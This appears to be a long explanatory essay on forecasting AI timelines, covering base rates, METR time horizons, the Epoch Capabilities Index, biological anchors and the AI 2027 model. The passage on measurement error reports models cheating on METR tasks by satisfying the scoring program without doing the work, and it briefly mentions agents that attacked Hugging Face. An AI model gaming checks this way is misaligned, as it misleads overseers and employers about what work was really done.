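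A forecaster can turn Hanson's history into a base rate in at least two ways. Two jumps in about 10,000 years suggest a 0.2 percent chance of another in any ten years. But the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred between jumps, which is about eight doublings, so she could also expect one jump for every eight doublings of output. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles about every 23 years, or 0.43 times in ten years, which gives a chance of about 5 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of 25, though both are based on the same two jumps.

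| Reference class | Assumption | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals | Even chance within 50 years | 7.8% |
| Ambitious research goals | 25% chance within 100 years | 2.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work | At most 1 in 130 for the first year | At most 4.8% |
| Jumps in economic growth | Two in 10,000 years | 0.2% |
| Jumps in economic growth | One every eight doublings of output | About 5% |

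The last two rows also describe a slightly different event, since something other than AI could cause a jump, and AGI could arrive without one. Davidson mentions economists who fit a single accelerating curve to world output, rather than Hanson's separate periods, and predict much faster growth this century. He also mentions that American output per person has grown very steadily for 150 years, which suggests no jump.

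Two people can agree about every historical fact in the table and still prefer different rows, because AGI is an ambitious research goal and would also transform work. To persuade each other, they would have to argue about which of those features determines how long AGI takes to build, and counting past cases can't settle that. They would need a theory of how AI progresses, which they were using base rates to avoid. Better data won't necessarily help. The best data Davidson found are on how long mathematicians take to settle notable conjectures, about a 1 in 170 chance per year, but he considers that class the least relevant because proving a theorem is so unlike building AGI.

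His reviewers suggested more classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing the work, replied that the same prior should apply to mind reading and to ending death from old age. Davidson had anticipated this worry. He thinks $p$ should be below about 1/100 if scientists are pursuing about ten transformative technologies and we expect fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed in a decade. This limit rules out the most optimistic values, though he puts little trust in the exact number.

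A sensible way to use the reference classes is to calculate an estimate from several of them and see how much the estimates vary. Here, most estimates fall between about 2 and 8 percent.

### How often technologies jump

Base rates can also help estimate how often progress suddenly leaps ahead of its trend. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for such leaps in 38 historical trends, from ship sizes to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group measured each leap by how many years of progress at the old rate it delivered at once. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years instead of the expected 100, the leap was worth 95 years.

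The researchers found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) contained at least one such leap. They had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so they treat the 32 percent figure as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

Nuclear weapons are the most famous example of discontinuous progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). But the study found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

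The choice of trend line can matter as much as the choice of measure. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes steady growth in ship size. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is probably the more useful case for AI. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they couldn't compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the record speed for the crossing quadrupled. Someone tracking both speed and range could have predicted this. AI agents might similarly improve gradually at a job and then take it over quite suddenly, once they become reliable enough to work without supervision.

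The study's overall rates are harder to apply. Trends averaged one large, clear leap per thousand years, which suggests about a 1 percent chance per decade, but many of those years were in centuries when little changed and few people kept records. These leaps also made up 1.4 percent of all new data points. At that rate, an AI benchmark with a new record every month would average more than one century-sized leap per decade. That is hard to believe, given that computer chess had no leap of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

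### The evidence that base rates ignore

The main objection to the method is that it ignores the most informative evidence. Davidson deliberately excludes what AI systems have achieved, how they compare with people, and what AI researchers think. The calendar-year calculation would give 2.6 percent even if the best AI system in 2026 could only play draughts. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power, the amounts investors are willing to risk, and the regular improvement of models with scale all provide information about the future. Davidson's method uses only the first of these, and only to count trials.

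A LessWrong reader who commented on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because it makes no sense to speak of a clear "first trial" at building AGI. The criticism is fair in that research doesn't consist of separate attempts with the same chance of success. Davidson tested how much this matters with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the earliest years very unlikely. With the chance of success within a century held fixed, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to between 5.4 and 6.9 percent. The answer therefore depends more on the guess about $p$ than on the unrealistic trials. The method also has no track record. Davidson proposed testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for future work.

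His reply to the main objection is that the result is only a starting point, which a forecaster should then adjust for the evidence it leaves out. A starting point is useful because it shows how strong that evidence must be to justify a given forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2.6 percent, or odds of about 1 to 37, and ends up at 50 percent after studying recent AI systems. She is treating that evidence as about 37 times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. If she had started from Laplace's 12 percent, the factor would be about 7.

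Agents that can finish a week's work are certainly more likely to exist if AGI is close than if it is far off. Whether they are five or fifty times more likely is a matter of judgment, but people can at least argue about a specific number. The forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she started from 11 percent because computing power is growing quickly, she can't cite that growth again as a reason to go higher.

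## Extrapolating measured trends in capability

Base rates leave out what present AI systems can do. Forecasters can include this by measuring how fast the systems' abilities have grown and extending the trend, a method that did relatively well in Mullins's study. For AI, they mostly extend METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

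### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a small AI model, and each comes with written instructions and a program that checks the solution. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

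An AI system then attempts each task several times without help, and the same program marks every run as a success or a failure. The time the AI takes doesn't count. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, where $t$ is the length of a task and $p(t)$ is the system's chance of completing it:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

A more capable system has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how much each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success. At 50 percent success the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The horizon for any other success rate $q$ differs from this by $|\ln(q/(1-q))|/\beta$ doublings, and is shorter if $q$ is above 50 percent and longer if it is below.

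Suppose a hypothetical system has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6. A one-hour task is four doublings shorter than that horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, a 92 percent chance. On a task of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the chance is 12 percent. The 80 percent horizon is about 3.2 hours, which is $\ln 4/0.6$, or 2.3, doublings below 16 hours.

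The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, and fit a straight line. A slope of three doublings a year means a doubling time of four months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the fitting procedure didn't create the steady growth.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. METR (2026) then expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend.

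| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks alone made growth since 2023 look about 20 percent faster. It lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. But the choice of starting year matters even more, and forecasters can't use a statistical test to determine which period the future will resemble.

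### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

A single test can track progress only for a few years, because early systems fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore links many tests with item response theory, a set of methods that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each system $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The expected score is

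$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A computer finds the capability of each system, and the difficulty and slope of each test, that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A system with a capability of 150 should score 88 percent on the easy test and 50 percent on the hard one. Another system that took only the hard test and scored 73 percent has a capability of 160. We can compare both systems with older ones that took only the easy test, as long as enough systems took both tests.

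The index's units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, since an index of 150 has no meaning by itself, unlike a horizon of five hours. The index is still useful for measuring how fast capability grows. Epoch puts growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

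Naam cites a rule of thumb that five of these points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. These doubling times agree well with METR's recent estimates, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

### From sixteen hours to a month of work

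METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. A forecaster who wants to know when a system could do a 167-hour task half the time needs the number of doublings between them:

$$\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$$

She multiplies this by each of the three doubling times in the table: the 89 days that METR measured for the period since 2024, a middle case of four months, and a slow case of 207 days, which is close to the seven months in the original paper. She then repeats the calculation for 80 percent success, starting from 3 hours.

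| Doubling time | From 16 hours, at 50 percent success | From 3 hours, at 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 207 days | 23 months | 39 months |

Counting from March 2026, the 50 percent dates run from January 2027 to February 2028, and the 80 percent dates from August 2027 to June 2029. The 80 percent standard requires 2.4 more doublings, which take seven months in the fast case and 16 months in the slow one. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80 percent time horizon at 4 hours rather than 3, and starting from 4 hours would bring the 80 percent dates forward by only one to three months.

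Many jobs need more than 80 percent reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. A 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would then mean a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes. The logistic curve with a $\beta$ of 0.6 gives about 5 minutes. Under either estimate, a system that can do two days' work half the time may not be dependable on a 15-minute task. It would take many runs to tell which estimate is closer.

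METR's newest measurements, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, can be used to update these dates. Faisal, relaying a report in *The Information*, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to a work month takes 2.1 doublings, or 6, 8 and 14 months at the three speeds in the table. Counted from Astra's release in September 2026, the new dates are March, May and November 2027. The middle date is almost the same as before, and the slow one is three months earlier.

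*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend in much the same way to estimate when it will reach a workday, a work week, a work month and a work year of 2,000 hours. It gives a range for each date by refitting the line 10,000 times to random selections of the models. These ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks, a limitation stated in the paper, so a forecaster who copied them would be overconfident.

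### How well the tasks measure real work

All the original tasks had solutions that a program could check, and developers can train models most effectively on such work. Benchmark scores can therefore rise faster than performance on the jobs the benchmark is supposed to represent. Using evidence from inside Google and OpenAI to support this point, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer.

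Some of the difference arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and according to Naam, an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Defenders of the trend can also reply that exponential growth quickly makes up for a constant gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam answers that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

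OpenAI's success rates from March to October allow a rough check on the benchmark trend. They rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If each range is treated as a single task length at its midpoint, and METR's curve is drawn through the two points for each month, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubles every five months, only a little slower than on the benchmark. But the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

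Naam seems right about reliable performance, but wrong if he means that progress on real work has been slow at every success rate. The calculation is crude, especially at an 80 percent success rate, where it extrapolates far beyond the data. It also ignores any change in the tasks researchers delegated.

A task's length is only part of what makes it difficult. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code to run models. METR's November update included some less tidy tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. For forecasting when AI could work as a manager or negotiator, a result like this is more informative than another doubling in the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

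### Few long tasks, and full benchmarks

METR knows least about the longest tasks, which matter most for predicting the next few years. In the January collection, 31 tasks were supposed to take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. This is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a projected date by about five months if the doubling time is four months.

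The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test. Ordinary engineers would then have needed longer for those tasks than METR assumed, and the true horizons of recent models would be growing faster than the chart shows.

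A benchmark also becomes less precise as models approach a perfect score, a problem researchers call saturation. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longer software tasks at least some of the time. When a system does this well, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is near or beyond the longest tasks in the benchmark, where a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

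Adding harder tasks solves this problem but makes the new results less comparable with the old, as happened in January. The Epoch index handles replacement better because it can link a new benchmark to an old one through systems tested on both. But it can't recover information from a saturated benchmark. On the invented test with a difficulty of 130, systems with capabilities of 170 and 180 would score 98.2 and 99.3 percent, and a few errors in the answer key could hide the difference.

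Cheating is another source of error. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and METR has to decide how to count such a run. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and didn't consider any of them robust.

Suppose that in ten runs on 16-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly in four, fails in four and cheats in two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if those runs are left out. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, the corresponding horizons are 10, 26 and 16 hours. At four months per doubling, counting cheating as failure rather than success delays the forecast date for reaching a work-month horizon by more than five months.

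Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what work a model will do for an employer, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Cheating is also important evidence for anyone forecasting actors that ignore their instructions, and METR loses that evidence when it reduces the results to one number.

### Doubting the faster trend

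Forecasters in early 2025 had to decide whether growth in time horizons had sped up. METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that this estimate relied on only six data points. Preferring the seven-month trend was reasonable because it was based on six years of data. Extending that trend from o3's 110 minutes would have given a horizon of about nine and a half hours for September 2026, about a quarter of the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra.

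When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. Another user of the forum LessWrong called this strong evidence against the steepening curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. The curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, and the user doubted that a model with even eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear by then. By Naam's figures, a model with a 4-hour horizon arrived in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve projected.

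Cotra (2026) describes the same mistake in her own forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because she knew recent growth might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. She also points out that agents had completed some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser.

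Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and Astra came out a little over nine months later. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with METR's January estimates gives Astra a horizon of 14 hours if horizons double every 196 days, 24 hours if they double every 131 days, and 49 hours if they double every 89 days. Astra's result of a work week is closest to the fastest of these trends. The comparison is limited because METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes and Astra's result comes from a different set of tasks, but it still suggests that Cotra's small adjustment gave recent growth too little weight.

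A forecaster in that position should give weight to both trends rather than simply switch to the faster one. If she thinks they are equally likely to continue, she should give each half of her probability, which produces a much wider range than a single line between them. The trend since 2024 also covers less than three years, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula it provides little evidence about 2030.

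*METR time horizons now 10x year* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but couldn't keep multiplying it once it made up a large share of the total. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet, but the argument applies equally to 2027.

### A steady or a steepening curve

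A straight line on METR's chart means that every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. One reason is that a person who can manage a six-month project needs few new skills to manage a year-long one. Another is that AI may increasingly speed up AI research.

The choice of curve makes little difference at first. Suppose the next doubling from 16 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work month after 12 months and a work year after 21 months, compared with 14 and 28 months if every doubling takes four months. After 40 months it becomes infinite. A forecaster who interprets this as a system that can finish tasks of any length has assumed that result by choosing the curve.

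Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes apparent changes in the speed of progress harder to interpret. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 60 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 86 days, but much of that increase fell in the easy range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days. Comparing pairs of models is a rough method, but it suggests that the 89-day figure overstates how fast the underlying ability was growing, although 113 days is still much shorter than seven months.

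The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that results from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks unreleased models rule this out, citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found improvement at roughly twice the earlier rate. Forecasters outside Anthropic can't check most of the evidence for this finding.

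Progress so far has been slower than the steepest curves predicted. Naam recalls that the fast version of the *AI 2027* forecast had systems completing tasks several months long by late 2026, while METR's reported figure is about a week. The steepening curve predicted 4-hour tasks a few months too early and longer tasks much too early, but the old trend, which doubled every seven months, was much too slow. As of late 2026, a steady doubling time of about four months is a sensible central assumption for the next year or so, though the actual pace could be faster or slower.

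### Why no task length is a role

As *The Customer Is the Builder* notes, a time horizon of a month measures how long the work takes a human expert, not how long an agent can run unattended. It also doesn't measure whether an agent can do a month of an ordinary job, which involves many shorter tasks, changing priorities and other people.

If task length were the only constraint, systems in 2026 could already do most of a purchasing manager's job, because the manager may never face a single task longer than a few days. But an agent that handles 99 percent of 2,000 annual purchases correctly still makes 20 mistakes a year, and a firm's willingness to accept them depends on what they cost and whether anyone catches them. The firm must also give the agent authority, which better performance on METR's tasks does not provide.

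In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. High index scores didn't mean that a model could adequately replace Epoch's staff, though Epoch is only one employer and its work is unusual.

Systems can also matter before they reach any chosen threshold. A forecaster waiting for a time horizon of one work-month would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents worked as a group, whereas METR measures a model working alone.

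To use a time horizon to forecast whether AI will take on a role, a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely that is if the capability exists. Suppose she gives a 70 percent chance that some system will have an 80 percent horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2028. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a large firm will have handed its purchasing to AI by then if such a system exists, and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 16 percent. Even if she became certain that the system would exist, this would rise only to 20 percent, so she would learn more by studying how firms delegate purchasing than by refining the trend line.

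## Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. That may be wrong if AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them, so some forecasters model the causes of progress instead. They estimate how much computing power developers will have, how productive researchers will be and how hard the remaining problems are, and calculate a date from these estimates. The resulting dates vary enormously. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months.

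### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She based her guesses about how much would be enough on biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the first 32 years of life (about a billion seconds). All the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed 10⁴¹. Most of her other anchors, which were based on training a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain, fell between these two figures.

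Cotra weighted the anchors and compared the resulting distribution with the computation developers could afford each year. That amount depended on their spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of their algorithms. Suppose training needs 10³⁴ operations, and the largest affordable run is equivalent to 10²⁶ and grows tenfold every three years. Developers would then close the gap, a factor of 10⁸, in 24 years, or in 12 if growth were twice as fast. If the biological estimate of the operations needed were off by a factor of 100, the 24-year figure would change by six years.

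Her median was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. By 2023, developers had passed the lowest anchor, a human lifetime, without transforming the economy, so that anchor was too low.

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept the idea of a computing requirement but let AI change the trends that determine when it is met. As AI improves in his model, it does a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research on chips and software. Chips and software then improve faster, and so does AI. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the time between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median was about three years, and with his central settings AI could do all cognitive tasks by around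 2040.

Davidson now has a much simpler model, which Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026. In this model, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep speeding up software research, without more chips. Whether this condition holds affects the predicted date far more than any fact about brains does.

### AI 2027, its critics and its grades

The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's *Our first project* describes the scenario, in which AI agents arrive by 2026, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and an "intelligence explosion" follows in late 2027, when AI improves itself extremely quickly.

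Readers often mistook these dates for the authors' median forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and others in the group had later medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the accompanying timelines forecast, also considered early dates less likely than the main team did.

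The best-known criticism of that forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous physicist titotal. It criticises, among other things, the steepening curve for time horizons, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last and the horizon becomes infinite within a few years. The horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds, so the present ability of AI hardly affects the forecast. titotal argued that neither theory nor the data gave good reason to choose this curve, and that the model's complexity made it hard to see how much the forecast depended on that choice.

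Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepted that the critique had found real errors but still defended a steepening curve, because an AI that can do everything people do must eventually manage tasks of any length. That argument supports some steepening at some point, but not that it had begun by 2025 or would be 10 percent per doubling. The group built a new model at the end of 2025 that put automated coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because the authors now expected smaller gains from AI before it could automate coding completely.

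Other sceptics accept the feedback loop but think it will be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes their view that shortages of computing power will hold back AI research, while regulation and the time needed to build factories will hold back automation. AI would automate a little of the economy, improve a little as a result, and repeat this over decades. *AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. This is certainly true up to a point, but the two sides disagree about how much more they can get.

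The authors have also compared their scenario's pace with actual progress. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that real progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

A forecaster can use such a grade to correct the scenario's remaining dates. If early 2027 means March, the scenario reaches automated coding 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 70 to 90 percent, it would happen between late May and the end of 2027. However, the people who wrote the scenario also graded it, and the grades cover only its opening, in which AI mostly gets better at things it could already partly do. It is too early to grade the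 scenario's most distinctive predictions, which are about what happens once AI takes over research.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The group's new model, the AI Futures Model, measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a developer doubles its chips and finds a method that needs half as much computation, its effective compute quadruples.

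More effective compute produces an AI that is better at coding. Researchers can then write experiments faster and try more of them, though experiments also need chips. How much they learn depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. They use what they learn to make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and produces a better AI. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows this loop.

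The first important threshold is the Automated Coder, an AI worth more to the leading company than all its human software engineers. After that, research taste matters more, until the Superhuman AI Researcher is worth more than the best human researchers. A revision in August added a requirement that a company train a new AI model before it benefits from better software, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

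The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes, which nobody can measure directly. The modellers first set this by time horizon, a method they dislike because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires, at 80 percent success, from three years of human work to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his doubling time of four months.

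The second method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The authors assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $U_0$ today and $U_{AC}$ for an Automated Coder, and the excess doubles every $T$ months, the wait is

$$T \times \log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

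| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Both alternative values for present uplift are based on evidence. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The value of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate. The two values differ more than threefold (or fifteenfold, counting only the part above 1), but switching between them moves the date by just 20 months. The authors prefer uplift to time horizons mainly because they are much less uncertain about which uplift corresponds to an Automated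 Coder than about which time horizon does.

The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue to estimate when it will reach the level that Lifland and colleagues associate with an Automated Coder. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is less encouraging than they suggest, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and already had dates in mind.

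The authors' medians for the Automated Coder moved a long way during 2026:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Kokotajlo put an 80 percent chance on a date between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They use the same model and discuss the same evidence, so most of this difference comes from how they judge the model's inputs and what it leaves out.

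### Why doubling staff productivity does not double progress

Companies often report how much faster their employees work with AI, but AI progress does not speed up by the same factor. A small model illustrates why.

About half the growth in effective compute since 2020 has come from better software, according to Astral Codex Ten, so take the other half to come from more chips. AI assistants speed up software research long before they speed up chip factories. Software research itself needs both staff and chips for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that multiplying staff productivity by $L$ with the same chips multiplies software progress by $\sqrt{L}$. The overall pace, compared with the old one, is then

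$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{L}$$

Doubling staff productivity speeds up overall progress by about 21 percent. Speeding it up by a factor of 1.7 would require staff to become 5.8 times as productive. If chips matter more than staff, and the model uses a fourth root instead of a square root, doubling productivity speeds up progress by only 9 percent.

Feedback then builds on this small start. Call the progress that people used to make in a year an "old year", and suppose that each old year of progress doubles staff productivity again. Updating once a year gives:

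| Year | Staff productivity at the start | Old years of progress made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 14 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 70 | 4.7 |

In the first three years, the company makes about as much progress as it would have made in five years at its old pace, and it makes nearly as much again in the fourth. In the first year, an outside observer would have trouble distinguishing it from a company that had simply hired well.

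The table leaves out the growing difficulty of research. Suppose each year of progress at the old pace also makes software improvements 41 percent harder to find, beyond what hiring and new chips make up for. Doubling productivity multiplies software progress by 1.41, so the two effects cancel and the pace stays at 1.21. Progress accelerates if difficulty grows more slowly than this and slows down if it grows faster. Most arguments about an intelligence explosion are about which of these is true, and nobody has a good measurement.

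Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates what this implies if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Suppose, for simplicity, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that research depends on coding and other work in the same way that software progress depends on staff and chips above. Eight times as much code then means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Putting 2.8 into the formula for $P$ gives a pace of 1.34, which means progress is about one-third faster.

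Even this may be too generous. One commenter on Kwa's post reports testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, someone who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output, even if coding took no time, and the company would have no use for eight times as much code. Anthropic's staff evidently merge eight times as much, so either the proportions can vary or much of the new code adds little. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

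### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's own contribution speeds up overall progress. Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess at it from public models and surveys. METR then published the first detailed outside assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data. They saw training data, computing budgets and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

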